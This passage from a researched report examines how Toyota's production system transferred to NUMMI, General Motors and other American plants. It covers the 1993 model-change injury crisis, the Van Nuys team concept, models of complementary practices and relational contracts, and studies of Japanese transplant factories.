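The weakness became a crisis in August 1992, when NUMMI began building the 1993 versions of its two cars, the Toyota Corolla and the Geo Prizm. NUMMI had followed Toyota's method of preparing for new models. Engineers from NUMMI and its suppliers were working with Toyota's designers in Japan more than two years before production started. In early 1991 a Pilot Team of one team leader from each production group went to Takaoka to help design the new line.

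Some of this preparation made jobs easier. When a member of the Pilot Team found that a lever for attaching the door latch was hard to reach, Toyota's designers lengthened it by half an inch. But the team had little or no training in ergonomics, and only two of its 34 members had been through a major model change.

A traditional American plant could close for twelve weeks or more to change models, while NUMMI closed for one week. NUMMI then restarted at four or five cars a day, compared with about 400 a shift normally, and stopped after each car to find out what had gone wrong. As the line sped up, jobs that had been easy at a slow pace became too much for one person.

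This time many parts didn't fit. NUMMI had added 36 new suppliers as it moved from Japanese to North American sources. In Japan, Toyota's engineers had altered many parts while working closely with local suppliers, and some of these changes never reached the drawings sent to the American firms, so those firms were working from outdated specifications.

A part that should have snapped into place in 10 seconds could take 20 or 30, on a line that allowed 60 seconds for the whole job. Workers pushed, wrenched and jerked the parts into position. NUMMI had suspended job rotation until everyone in a team had mastered a first job, because moving half-trained workers would have hurt quality and output, so the same person forced the same part into place all day. In the month after production started, the number of workers missing work because of job-related injuries or illnesses was 12 percent higher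 than a year earlier.

Gary Convis, the head of manufacturing, described a vicious circle. Injured workers stayed away, so team leaders had to take their places on the line. That left nobody to cover for workers while they trained for a second job, so rotation couldn't resume and more people got hurt.

Managers responded by trying to fix the parts and the design of the jobs, which would eventually help both safety and production. They gave less attention to stopgaps such as job rotation, which might have protected workers sooner, though with some loss of output. Fixing the root cause is usually good practice in a factory, but here the delay harmed the workers.

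### The regulator steps in

In October 1992, with injuries still rising, the union called in California's safety regulator, Cal-OSHA. In January 1993 the regulator issued two citations it classed as "serious". It found that NUMMI had not adequately evaluated ergonomic hazards when it planned the new model and had not corrected them quickly enough once production began. It added that anyone could have predicted the trouble with many of the jobs "from first principles".

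California had not yet adopted its ergonomics rule, which in 1997 became the first in the country, so the regulator relied on two clauses of a general rule that requires employers to identify and correct hazards.

NUMMI appealed, and the two sides settled about a year later. The trade website Cal-OSHA, which shares the regulator's name, reports that the parties filed the agreement with the state appeals board on February 11, 1994, and that a Special Order replaced the citations. The order required NUMMI to do more ergonomic monitoring, evaluation and training, and to hire more staff for that work.

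In the 1994 contract, the union obtained a representative for ergonomics alongside the existing one for safety, and had more senior managers take over the company's side of the joint safety committee. The contract also set out a procedure for resolving complaints about health, safety and ergonomics, and an attached letter explained how NUMMI would carry out the state's order.

### The next launch

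NUMMI's next big launch, the Tacoma pickup for 1995, began with *hansei*, Toyota's practice of reviewing a project before people forget its lessons. Everyone from top managers to the Pilot Team went over what had gone wrong with the 1993 cars, and NUMMI sent its suppliers a questionnaire. The company rewrote the binders of instructions that each section used for a model change, and it set a goal of cutting the plant's overall injury rate by 30 percent.

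This time every member of the Pilot Team had worked on at least one major model change and received extensive training in ergonomics. Engineers designed the truck to be easier to assemble. Workers rotated between at least two jobs from the first vehicle, which managers had thought they couldn't manage in 1992.

| | 1993 cars | 1995 truck |
|---|---|---|
| Parts needing continuous inspection and repair | about 70 of 1,000 | 20 of 784 |
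| Planned days to full output | 60 | 77 |
| Actual days to full output | 77 | 48 |

In the first three months, the truck area reported nearly 30 percent fewer injuries than in the previous year. It also reported fewer than the car line, although its record had been worse in earlier years. The truck line ran more slowly, at 96 seconds a vehicle instead of 60, but its improvement over its own past is still encouraging. NUMMI changed so much at once that it's impossible to tell from these results how much each measure helped, and better-fitting parts alone would have spared workers some strain.

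Rotating workers from the start was compatible with a fast launch. Managers in 1992 had treated rotation as a trade-off between safety and output, but the later launch was both safer and faster.

The regulator and the union deserve only part of the credit. Toyota's policy already called for a review after a launch, and managers had commercial reasons to avoid repeating a launch that ran 17 days late. But four earlier evaluations had not brought the injury rate down, and the new ergonomics representative and complaints procedure came only after the citations. *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997), a separate study of the episode, concludes that strong regulators and a strong voice for employees can make safety serve managers' own interests. A company that relies on its workers' ideas and effort risks losing both when workers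 feel it is neglecting their health.

The improvement was incomplete. In 1996 NUMMI fell behind on its injury goal, and managers hired an outside consultant to redesign the safety system without consulting the union. The union's safety representative complained that some jobs, such as overhead work, kept causing strains even though they had passed the company's evaluation. He said some workers still felt too intimidated to go to the medical department when they were hurting.

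But the formal arrangements lasted. The contract signed seven years later, NUMMI and UAW's *New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. and International Union* (2001), provides for a union coordinator for health, safety and ergonomics, who may accompany state inspectors around the plant. A joint committee with six members from each side must meet every month. If a worker and group leader can't settle a safety complaint, it goes to a section manager, who has five days to resolve it with the union before it moves up a level. It can eventually reach a senior vice president of the company and a vice president of the national union.

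According to Ergoweb's *Ergonomics is Important to Auto Workers*, the 2001 agreement also created a task force of eight full-time union members, paid by NUMMI, to check production jobs for ergonomic hazards. That is almost as many people as the entire safety department had a decade earlier. These are written commitments, though, and don't show whether fewer workers got hurt.

### Toyota's flaw or NUMMI's?

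A sceptic could say that NUMMI faithfully copied a system that was already hard on its workers, so this was not a failure of transfer. The evaluation method and the rapid model change were both Toyota's. If the system is "management by stress", as critics argued in Against the Current (1989), injuries result from its design.

Takaoka is hard to reconcile with this view because it used the same production system, yet several people whom Adler and colleagues interviewed believed it had fewer ergonomic problems than NUMMI. This is an impression rather than a measured rate, but the union's safety representative gave specific reasons for it. He said that in Japan, managers took workers' problems more seriously, group leaders had more time for safety, parts fitted better, and people moved off the line by their early thirties.

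Takaoka's production workers were young, male and similar in build. NUMMI's were older, and nearly a fifth were women. An evaluation method that overlooks extended joints and finger movements may do little harm when the workers are all fit young men who will soon leave the line. If so, the method was already flawed at Takaoka, but the makeup of the workforce kept the flaw from showing until Toyota took the method to California. An AI developer that borrows another company's safety tests could have a similar problem if that company makes up for gaps in the tests in ways that nobody has written down.

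Understaffing probably explains a good deal, but safety practices may still have failed to transfer. A large safety staff was part of how Takaoka worked, and Toyota did not reproduce it at NUMMI. Sharing the plant with GM doesn't fully explain this, because Toyota owned the Kentucky plant outright and staffed safety there at about a third of Takaoka's level.

When Adler interviewed NUMMI's workers before the 1993 launch, even the critics mostly blamed avoidable flaws in how managers ran the system. The truck launch supports their view, because NUMMI kept Toyota's methods and used one of them, the review, to make the work safer. Adler and colleagues are more cautious about the plant's mixed record as a whole, leaving open how much of it came from NUMMI's own history and personalities and how much from deeper limits of the Toyota model.

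## General Motors' attempts to copy NUMMI

General Motors co-owned NUMMI and could study Toyota's methods from the inside. Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts and the Decline of General Motors*, estimate that GM still needed more than two decades to imitate those methods consistently. By then it was too late to save the company. They put GM's share of the American market at 46 percent in 1980 and 20 percent in 2009, the year it went bankrupt.

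GM had plenty of money. Between 1980 and 1985 it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than Toyota and Honda were then worth together. But at first its senior managers did not believe they had a problem. Through the 1970s they attributed the success of Japanese carmakers to low wages and poor working conditions, and they dismissed data on Toyota's productivity as wrong or misleading. Helper and Henderson suspect that decades of weak competition had left them unprepared.

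This explains why GM started late but not why it was so slow afterwards. By the 1990s GM had decided to adopt Toyota's practices, and researchers had described them in detail, partly using data from GM's own plants.

### The first managers to return

GM sent a first group of 16 managers, later known as the "NUMMI commandos", to work with Toyota in Fremont. One of them, Steve Bera, left GM after his two years in Fremont because he feared getting lost in the rest of the company, according to Lean Blog's *Steve Bera, Reflections on NUMMI and #Lean, Part 2* (2016).

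Lou Farinola, who later led GM's worldwide manufacturing system, was working for a personnel director at Cadillac when a GM group returned from NUMMI. He told the Lean Enterprise Institute that people at Cadillac argued over what to do with the group. His boss wanted its members to run a plant and demonstrate the new system, but others wanted them to advise the existing manufacturing managers, and that view prevailed. GM soon dispersed the group across the company, although John Shook, who interviewed Farinola, had heard that its members asked to stay together.

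Advisers could explain to managers why line stops were worth welcoming, but they could not change the production targets that made managers dread stopping the line, whereas Toyota's people ran the departments at NUMMI in the early years.

The returning managers also met colleagues who thought they had nothing to learn. The managers emphasized teams, but Cadillac's new assembly plant already had teams and team coordinators, so its leaders believed they had "done teams". Farinola says GM took many years to understand how managers had to behave for teams to work. *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (Inkpen, 2008) describes these first advisers as isolated "itinerants" who had no shared language with their colleagues for what they had learned. This fits Szulanski's finding that a recipient's ability to absorb a practice matters more than its willingness, and a recipient that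 already has a superficially similar practice may be especially hard to teach.

### Van Nuys

GM's best-known attempt to copy NUMMI was at its Van Nuys plant in Los Angeles, which built the Chevrolet Camaro and Pontiac Firebird. The plant had been at risk of closure since 1982. According to Nagel's *General Motors Introduces Team Concept*, union members and local allies threatened to boycott GM cars in Los Angeles if GM closed it. In January 1984 GM's president agreed to keep the plant open for two more years.

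GM then sent a new manager, Ernest Schaefer. By the end of 1985 he was telling workers that a Japanese-style "team concept", already in use at NUMMI, would help save their jobs. They approved it in spring 1986 by only 53 percent to 47. *GM Workers at Van Nuys Clash Over Work Rules* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that when three officials of the union branch held a news conference in April 1987 about their lawsuit to stop the plan, more than 300 branch members came to support the plan and heckle them.

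The new system started in May 1987, and much of it looked like NUMMI's. Workers belonged to teams, met weekly and could stop the line. Electric boards hung above the floor, and chimes sounded when someone had a problem. But workers received less training than NUMMI's production workers, who had about six weeks of it. The Los Angeles Times' *State’s Two Car Plants* (1990) reports that workers in the new system spent at least seven days in a classroom, where instructors taught group psychology and communication skills.

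By the end of September, Van Nuys was 1,500 cars behind schedule. Schaefer publicly blamed the complicated design of the new models. But he told the workers that GM was losing customers because they stopped the line too often, and the plant manager sent them a letter reproaching them for it. The workers had had the right to stop the line for only a few months.

Chris Mathis, a second-shift worker, told the newspaper that nobody had learned a teammate's job because managers were "too busy keeping the line moving". At one team meeting, he said, the foreman listed the ways workers could be fired. Larry Barker, a welder, described a night when the plant ran out of a panel for one side of the car. A supervisor spent 20 minutes trying to hammer in the panel for the other side before the company sent the shift home.

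The newspaper compared the two plants in January 1990:

| Measure | Van Nuys | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers absent on a typical day | 17% | 6% |
| Cars needing no repair after final inspection | about 35% | 85% |
| Hours of labour per car | about 32 | about 25 |
| Robots | 24 | 220 |

The inspection figure for Van Nuys covers one month and NUMMI's covers 13, and the plants built very different cars. NUMMI's robots account for some of the difference in labour. But the market research firm J.D. Power also rated Van Nuys second-lowest for quality among GM's 21 North American plants in 1988, more than a year after the team concept began.

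GM closed its Van Nuys plant in August 1992, and a better management system might not have saved it. The Los Angeles Times' *On the Line in Van Nuys* (1988) reports that a Camaro or Firebird cost about $400 more to build there than in the Midwest, because GM had to ship in the parts. GM then shipped most of the finished cars back east of the Rockies. The models were ageing, and their monthly sales had fallen from 24,000 in November 1983 to about 13,000 five years later.

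The workers' situation also differed from that at Fremont. Van Nuys had never shut, and GM had threatened closure so often that the threats had lost their force. "We've been scared so much we don't think about it any more," one worker said. Workers also had reasons to be suspicious of the new system. According to a radio transcript quoted in Lean Blog's *What GM Failed to Learn from NUMMI*, greater efficiency stood to eliminate a quarter of the plant's jobs, and the team concept weakened the seniority rights of long-serving workers. Those rights already divided the workforce. The Los Angeles Times' *The Team Lost* reported that members rejected work sharing, which spreads a shortage of work across employees instead of laying some off, in a vote that split largely by seniority.

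Van Nuys had no equivalent of NUMMI's no-layoff policy, and GM laid off 400 workers there in the summer of 1989. Stephen Yokich, who headed the union's GM department, toured the plant that autumn and said that GM couldn't simply choose the parts of the Japanese system it wanted.

### Photographing the factory

A vice president at GM apparently ordered a manager to make a GM plant look like NUMMI by photographing "every square inch" of NUMMI and reproducing whatever the pictures showed. Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised GM, told the story in a documentary by the radio programme This American Life, rebroadcast as *NUMMI 2015* (2015). Liker said the manager realized at once that this was crazy, because nobody can photograph employees' motivation or good relations between a union and management.

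Liker told the story second-hand and named neither man, so it is weak evidence about how GM's leaders generally thought. Helper and Henderson believe it fits a wider pattern of GM managers attributing Toyota's advantage to tools, such as equipment for changing stamping dies quickly, and to low inventories. If Toyota's practices work only together, copying all of them is better than choosing a few, so the order made some sense, but the man who gave it wrongly assumed that all of the practices were visible.

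### Why half a system can be worse than none

Economists call practices complementary when each is worth more if the others are present. Helper and Henderson cite the economists Milgrom and Roberts, who argued that strong complementarities slowed the spread of Toyota's techniques.

The andon cord is a good example. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. Suppose a plant is considering a cord and a programme to train teams in solving problems. These invented figures show the change in its yearly profit, in millions of dollars:

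| | No trained teams | Trained teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No cord** | 0 | +2 |
| **Cord** | −10 | +30 |

Workers catch faults early and remove the causes when they have both the cord and trained teams. If a plant has only the cord, workers stop the line but nobody can find the cause of the fault, so the plant loses production time and the same faults recur the next day. Trained teams without the cord can solve problems but have no quick way to raise them while the car is still in front of them.

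Let *f* be the plant's profit under a given set of practices, *A* the cord and *B* the trained teams. The practices are complementary if

*f*(*A*,*B*) − *f*(*B*) > *f*(*A*) − *f*(neither).

The left side is the gain from adding the cord to a plant with trained teams, here 30 − 2 = 28. The right side is the gain from adding it to a plant without them, here −10 − 0 = −10. Rearranging the inequality shows that training also adds more in a plant that has the cord (40) than in one that doesn't (2).

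A careful manager who tests one change at a time will therefore go wrong. If she starts with the cord, she loses $10 million and removes it. If she starts with training, the small gain may not seem worth the trouble. Either way, she doesn't see the $30 million from doing both. Ten practices have 1,024 possible combinations, too many for any company to try.

Inkpen reports that GM first put individual pieces of Toyota's system, including andon cords and error-proofing stations, into its own plants. They failed because they depended on a team structure that those plants did not have.

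Complementarity can't be the whole explanation, because a company that knows which practices belong together can introduce them together, and by the early 1990s GM could read about the full set. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) argues that firms in this position may know what to do and want to do it, but be unable to get their organizations to do it.

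### Promises that no court can enforce

Gibbons and Henderson explain this with relational contracts, informal agreements that people keep because they value their future dealings with each other. GM could not write a formal contract for the andon cord, since nobody can list in advance every fault that justifies stopping the line. The worker has to trust the supervisor not to punish an honest mistake, and the supervisor has to trust the worker not to pull the cord just to rest.

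Either side can break the understanding, and the other can retaliate. A supervisor may punish workers for pulling the cord or use their suggestions to cut jobs. Workers may respond by skipping work, sabotaging the line or pulling the cord constantly. The high absence rate at Van Nuys is consistent with such retaliation, though workers could also have been skipping work because they expected the plant to close.

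A simple model shows when a promise will hold. Suppose a manager has promised not to punish workers for stopping the line. Each year she cooperates by keeping the promise, she receives a payoff of *C*. If she breaks it, she gets a larger payoff, *D*, for one year, because frightened workers keep the line moving and she meets her target. After that, workers no longer trust her and let faults pass, so she gets only *P* a year, which is less than *C*. These payoffs include anything she cares about, such as money, her reputation and how pleasant her job is.

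At an interest rate of *r*, a payment of one dollar every year, starting next year, is worth 1/*r* dollars today. Keeping the promise is therefore worth *C* + *C*/*r*, and breaking it is worth *D* + *P*/*r*. The manager does at least as well by keeping it if

*C* + *C*/*r* ≥ *D* + *P*/*r*, which rearranges to *r* ≤ (*C* − *P*)/(*D* − *C*).

The top of the fraction is what she loses every year once trust is gone, and the bottom is what she gains this year by breaking her word.

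Suppose *C* is 100, *D* is 120 and *P* is 90. The promise holds if *r* is no more than 10/20, or 50 percent. At an ordinary interest rate of 10 percent, keeping the promise is worth 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 and breaking it is worth 120 + 900 = 1,020, so she keeps it.

Now suppose she also has a 50 percent chance each year of moving to another job, after which the plant's future no longer affects her. A dollar due next year is then worth only about 45 cents (0.5/1.1) to her today. That equals an interest rate of 120 percent, far above the limit, so she breaks the promise. Van Nuys had three plant managers in three years.

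A crisis can also lead a manager who expects to stay to break the promise. If the plant falls badly behind schedule and breaking the promise would bring her 220 this year, the interest-rate limit drops to 10/120, or about 8 percent. At an interest rate of 10 percent, she now does slightly better by breaking it, with 1,120 against 1,100. This may have happened at Van Nuys in September 1987, when the plant was 1,500 cars behind.

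Gibbons and Henderson cite evidence of similar behaviour elsewhere. In laboratory games, people cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. Across 161 countries from 1960 to 2006, governments were more likely to seize foreign-owned oil assets when political institutions were weak and when oil prices were high, which made seizure more tempting. None of this evidence tests the theory inside a car factory, and Gibbons and Henderson present their explanation for why good practices spread slowly as a hypothesis.

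### Credibility and clarity

In the model, everyone knows what counts as keeping the promise. Gibbons and Henderson think this is often untrue, particularly when a relationship is new. They therefore distinguish credibility (whether people believe you will keep your promise) from clarity (whether they understand what you promised).

GM lacked credibility with its workers. In 1984 it said it wanted to change the union contract to support teams and joint problem-solving, but a leaked internal memo then suggested it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. Bera told This American Life that some GM plants installed andon cords and then yelled at workers who pulled them. Workers in those plants would have understood the official rule but had no reason to trust it.

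Clarity is a separate difficulty because two honest parties can hold different understandings for years without noticing. Gibbons and Henderson give the example of Credit Suisse, which took control of the American investment bank First Boston. For two years the whole industry did badly, and First Boston's bankers received low bonuses, similar to those at rival firms. In the third year the bank did better than before but worse than its competitors, and it paid bonuses that were higher than before but lower than its competitors'. The bankers were outraged because they thought the rule was to match the market, while the Swiss thought it was to pay for performance. Both rules had led to low bonuses in the first two years, so the disagreement had not shown. Many prominent bankers left.

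Problems of credibility and clarity are often hard to tell apart. In 1990 Helper visited a GM parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, where managers had invited suggestions and trained workers in statistical quality control. The workers sent in many ideas and carefully filled out charts, but management had assigned nobody to read them. The workers felt betrayed and went back to their old habits. Perhaps the managers never meant to listen, or didn't realize that asking for suggestions committed them to answering. Helper and Henderson concede that, looking back, they can't easily separate the roles of the two problems in GM's failures.

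### How GM eventually learned

GM's later record was much better. Jack Smith, who had led GM's team in the negotiations to set up NUMMI, became chief executive in 1992. *Learning through alliances* (Inkpen, 2005) credits knowledge from NUMMI with a key part in GM's steady improvement in quality and productivity. A technical liaison office managed the learning. GM assigned managers to NUMMI and arranged tours for others, senior leaders took part, and a network of people spread what they had learned. One experienced manager, Jamie Hresko, spent several weeks as an ordinary operator on NUMMI's assembly line, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *New United Motors Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI)*.

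The people who came back were also in a stronger position than the first group. Farinola says their numbers grew and they began moving into jobs where they ran operations. In 1992, GM opened a plant in Eisenach, Germany, as a showcase for lean production. Its leader had learned Suzuki's production system at CAMI, a plant in Canada. GM Europe also hired many managers from Toyota and NUMMI, so that there would be enough of them to make the change last. It then used Eisenach to train manufacturing leaders from across Europe.

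GM also tried the system in an existing American plant. In 1994 it chose the Cadillac assembly plant where the earlier advisers had had little effect. The plant's material director, who had spent two years at NUMMI, began with the flow of parts. He and his colleagues aimed to keep no more than four hours' supply at each workstation and one day's supply in the plant. The change improved business results and created a few extra jobs that most workers considered desirable. Farinola's team could then change the workstations and the assembly line.

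The Cadillac case qualifies the theory of complementary practices by showing that a company doesn't always have to change everything at once if it can find a part of the system that pays for itself and prepares for the rest. Cadillac's starting point may also have helped build trust, because the first visible result was new jobs rather than layoffs.

In 1996 GM decided to build plants in Poland, China, Thailand and Argentina, and Smith directed all four to use the same operating system. Staff from GM's regions met at Eisenach to write it, and it became GM's Global Manufacturing System. New plants had an advantage because their managers had not yet broken any promises to the workers. But these plants also had new equipment and layouts, so their success doesn't show how much the absence of broken promises mattered. Inkpen describes changes at Orion, an existing plant, which suggests that staff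 at an old plant could learn too.

Inkpen attributes GM's eventual success mainly to systematic arrangements for transferring knowledge, which overcame the difficulty and ambiguity of that knowledge. Inkpen also credits trial and error. The two explanations are compatible, since GM learned from its early failures that isolated advisers and copied equipment were not enough.

GM improved its learning in the factories, but its relations with suppliers collapsed in the early 1990s. In Helper's surveys, suppliers in 1989 were more likely to expect help from GM than from Ford or Chrysler if a rival offered a better deal. By 1993 they again felt that they could not trust GM. In between, GM had lost nearly $5 billion in North America in a single year. The new team under Smith, the chief executive whom Inkpen credits with the learning programme, included Ignacio López, who demanded that suppliers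 bid again for all their contracts.

Helper and Henderson conclude that GM did not have a system with most of Toyota's practices in place across the company until well into the 2000s. They attribute its eventual adoption largely to managers trained at NUMMI and at Saturn, GM's own experimental car company, who had gradually spread through the firm. Farinola was more satisfied with standardized work, quality, material flow and continuous improvement than with employee involvement, which he called GM's biggest challenge, especially in older plants. This admission is more credible because he had run the system himself and had reason to praise it. GM's factories seem to have followed Toyota's rules more fully than their workers came to value them.

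### Did Detroit fail to learn?

Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* rejects the idea that GM and its rivals could have avoided their crisis by learning from NUMMI sooner. It says that the American car industry "did adopt Toyota's lean system", and that this brought workers more repetitive jobs, more stress and worn-out bodies. Mike Parker, the critic of "management by stress", also accuses the radio programme of blaming workers for being stuck in old ways. He points out that at several unionized plants with versions of the system, including NUMMI, workers voted out the union leaders who had championed it.

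Whether Detroit adopted lean production depends on the date and on what counts as adoption. In the 1980s American companies often talked about teams, and Van Nuys had them. But surveys of car plants around the world between 1986 and 1993 showed only slow progress towards a Toyota-style system. Labor Notes' claim is better supported for the 2000s, when GM had the system widely in place and still went bankrupt.

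Parker's complaint about blaming workers also has support from Mark Graban, a promoter of lean production who writes Lean Blog and defends Toyota's system against Labor Notes. Graban worked as an engineer at a GM engine plant in the 1990s and says its former managers got in the way of union members who were trying to put quality first. He also finds it hard to blame the workers at Van Nuys for opposing a change that might have eliminated their jobs.

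Labor Notes implies that GM's decline had other causes but says little about them. The usual explanation is the cost of pensions and health care for retired workers, which one estimate put at about $1,600 a car in 2005. Helper and Henderson accept that this was a real handicap, but argue that weak demand hurt GM more, since in 2000 its cars sold for about $3,000 less than comparable Toyotas and Hondas. Much of the cost per car also resulted from the decline itself, because GM was spreading its obligations to retired workers over fewer sales. If GM had kept its 1980 market share until 2009, its labour costs per car would have been half as high.

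## Evidence from many factories

NUMMI and Van Nuys were both unusual plants. Toyota sent hundreds of its own people to NUMMI, and GM had spent years threatening to close Van Nuys. But by the late 1980s, Japanese companies had opened enough factories in the United States for researchers to study what usually happened when a company took its management system abroad.

### What Japanese car plants brought with them

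In *Transfer and Replication of Organizational Capabilities*, Florida and Kenney describe their 1988 survey of American parts factories owned or part-owned by Japanese companies. They had addresses for 196 factories, and 73 replied. They also visited six of the seven Japanese-run car assembly plants then operating in the country, where they and their team interviewed more than 100 people, from executives to assembly workers.

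| Practice | Share of parts factories using it, 1988 |
|---|---|
| Production workers do routine quality checks | 99% |
| Workers rotate between jobs within a team | 87% |
| Workers maintain their own machines | 80% |
| Work teams | 77% |
| Just-in-time control of stock | 69% |
| Production workers help design their own jobs | 61% |
| Quality circles (groups that meet to improve the work) | 44% |

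The assembly plants all had teams, job rotation and just-in-time production. None had more than four job classifications, while a typical plant run by Detroit's big three carmakers had about 90. In the survey, 86 percent of suppliers said their manufacturing was "exactly the same" as or "very similar" to what they would find in Japan.

Employment terms changed more than production did, as they had at NUMMI. The unionized assembly plants put job security into their contracts, the non-union ones gave informal assurances, and the parts suppliers offered no formal guarantee.

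A survey like this records the practices reported at each plant. To learn more, Florida and Kenney asked Japanese managers who had worked in both Japan and the United States how much of Japan's continuous improvement they had reproduced with American workers. Honda's managers said all of it. A Toyota manager estimated 60 percent at the company's Kentucky plant and 40 to 50 percent at NUMMI. Mazda and Nissan officials said about 50 percent, and managers at the Subaru-Isuzu plant said about 30 percent.

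These are rough guesses, and Honda's managers had reason to flatter their own plant. But all these plants had teams and job rotation, so a checklist would have missed most of the difference between them. The interviews also suggested that production workers adapted fairly easily, while American middle managers, especially those from Detroit, did not. Some plants responded by promoting shop-floor workers to supervisor.

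A second survey in 1994 makes the first harder to interpret. It included American-owned factories that supplied the Japanese assembly plants, and 74 percent of them had teams, compared with 76 percent of the Japanese-owned suppliers. The American-owned factories had also used quality circles for longer, about six years on average compared with about four. They did not obviously learn this from their customers, since those that sold mainly to a Japanese assembly plant were no more likely than the rest to have adopted such practices.

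By 1994, then, finding teams in a Japanese-owned parts factory was poor evidence that its owner had brought them from Japan. The word "teams" may also have meant different things in different plants, as it did at Cadillac.

### Cars and electronics

Japanese electronics companies were opening American factories at the same time. Kenney and Florida (1995) compared them with the Japanese carmakers in *The Transfer of Japanese Management Styles in Two US Transplant Industries*. They found that the carmakers had transferred most of the central features of their system with some adaptation, while most of the electronics plants had adopted prevailing American management practice.

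Factories in both industries had Japanese owners and American workers, so national culture alone can't explain the contrast. Kenney and Florida conclude that transfer happens only when managers make a "considered and sustained effort", and that many electronics managers never seriously tried.

This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the carmakers tried harder. They may have done so partly because they needed the system more. Johnson Controls, an American company, delivered finished seats to Toyota's Kentucky plant every four hours, and a plant that keeps so little stock can't tolerate a supplier with erratic quality. Florida and Kenney found that transfer was more likely in industries with supply chains this tight. An electronics company that could compete without the system had less reason to work at transferring it.

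Which industry researchers studied has also caused some confusion. Milkman's (1991) study of Japanese plants in California found little sign of transfer, but Richard Florida and others objected that its sample came mainly from electronics plants in Southern California.

*Foreign Direct Investment, Management Practices, and Social Capital*, by Doeringer and Terkla, found more transfer in some industries outside cars and electronics. It compared 28 new Japanese-owned plants with 20 new American-owned ones, matched as closely as possible by industry and state. The plants made products such as circuit boards, dashboards and machine tools. Both groups had similar technology, hired similar workers and paid similar wages. But the Japanese-owned plants were about 50 percent more likely to train new workers intensively, and more than eight times as likely to offer high job security. All of them had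 special arrangements for consulting employees, compared with two in five of the American-owned plants.

Because the plants were matched, this is better evidence than a survey of Japanese-owned plants alone. But the study covers only new plants that their parent companies regarded as flagships, where owners were likely to make an effort. The Japanese-owned plants also added jobs faster, at 20 percent a year compared with 6 percent, though Doeringer and Terkla acknowledge that those plants may simply have started smaller.

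One of their cases suggests that the Japanese approach was not the only good one. An American-owned engine plant in Georgia set out to "engineer the operator out" and used its quality circles to pass instructions down to workers. Its parent company considered the plant one of its most efficient.

### Scoring hybrid factories

Abo's *The Hybrid Factory* presents the results of a ten-year project by American and Japanese researchers on Japanese car and electronics companies in the United States. The researchers start from a dilemma. A company that opens a factory abroad has to apply its home system to keep its advantage over local firms, but it also has to adapt to local workers, laws and customs. The researchers tried to measure where each factory stood between applying the home system and adapting to local conditions.

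*International Transferability of the Japanese Production System* (Kumon, 1994) describes how researchers visited each plant and scored it on 23 items, such as job rotation, wages and maintenance. An item got 5 points if the practice matched the company's plants in Japan and 1 point if it matched local firms. In North America in 1989, the average score was 3.5 for car assembly plants, 3.6 for car parts plants, 3.2 for semiconductor plants and 2.7 for home electronics plants. These scores support Kenney and Florida's contrast and show that electronics plants also differed among themselves.

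Kumon then used the same scale to compare car plants in three places:

| Items | United States and Canada (9 plants) | Britain (2 plants) | Taiwan (5 plants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Work organization | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Wage system (part of work organization) | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Labour relations | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Things brought in ready-made, such as Japanese managers, equipment and parts | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

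The overall averages are nearly identical, but plants in different countries differed in how they organized work and set pay. Kumon expected the British plants to resemble the American ones, because both countries had rigid job demarcation and a history of hostility between managers and unions. But the British plants' work organization was closer to that of the plants in Taiwan. The British plants based pay partly on supervisors' assessments, as in Japan, while the American plants paid an hourly rate for the job.

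Labour relations scored highest in North America, where Kumon thought local conditions were hostile to the Japanese system. Kumon attributes this to the companies taking the most care where they expected the most trouble. In *Japanese Hybrid Factories in Australia*, Bayari (2010) likewise found that labour relations had transferred better than other parts of the system.

The bottom row is relevant to whether a practice can transfer without the people who developed it. The American plants relied heavily on Japanese managers, machines and parts. The British and Taiwanese plants followed Japanese methods at least as closely with far less of this support, and in three of the five Taiwanese plants the local partner was in charge. However, Taiwan's customs were already closer to Japan's, and the British evidence comes from only two plants.

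A more basic weakness of the scale is that a high score can mean either that a practice transferred or that it was already there. For example, a plant in Taiwan got 5 points for its simple job classifications, but it had not needed to change anything because local firms had never had the complicated American kind. *Hybridization Revisited* (Olejniczak and Itohisa, 2017) criticizes this line of research for staying close to older cultural explanations even though it takes the idea of hybrids from evolutionary biology.

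### An experiment in Indian textile plants

None of these studies can show what would have happened if the same plant had not adopted the practices. Perhaps well-run companies adopt good practices and would have done well anyway. An experiment deals with this problem by choosing the adopters at random.

*Does Management Matter?* describes an experiment that Bloom, Eifert and colleagues ran with large Indian textile firms between 2008 and 2010. They hired an international consulting firm, which spent a month diagnosing problems at each plant. The consultants then stayed for four more months at a randomly chosen group of plants to help managers carry out the recommendations. The researchers tracked 38 practices, including recording defects, controlling stock and maintaining machines before they broke down, all of which overlap with lean production.

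Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with the control plants. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which summarizes such trials, defects fell by about a third and annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant. The consulting cost $75,000 per treated plant at a reduced rate.

The control plants, which received only the diagnosis, adopted some of the simpler recommendations but typically left out more complex ones, such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined responsibilities. An AI company that reads a rival's published safety framework gets something closer to the month of diagnosis than to the four months of help.

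Firms had not already adopted the practices, even though doing so could raise profits. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that lack of information seemed to be the main reason, though it calls the evidence speculative. Managers had often never heard of the less common practices. They knew about the common ones, such as measuring defects, but apparently did not believe these would raise profits.

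### Do most lean programmes fail?

Managers and consultants often say that most attempts at lean production fail, usually citing a figure of around 70 percent, but two similar estimates are not measured failure rates for lean programmes. One is a likely source of the claim. In *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), the consultants Michael Hammer and James Champy guessed that 50 to 70 percent of companies that redesigned their processes from scratch did not get the dramatic results they wanted. They called the estimate unscientific, and it was not about lean production. The economist David McKenzie, in the World Bank's *The Toyota way or Entropy?*, mentions a consulting firm's estimate that two-thirds of "transformation initiatives" fail, a category much broader than lean production.

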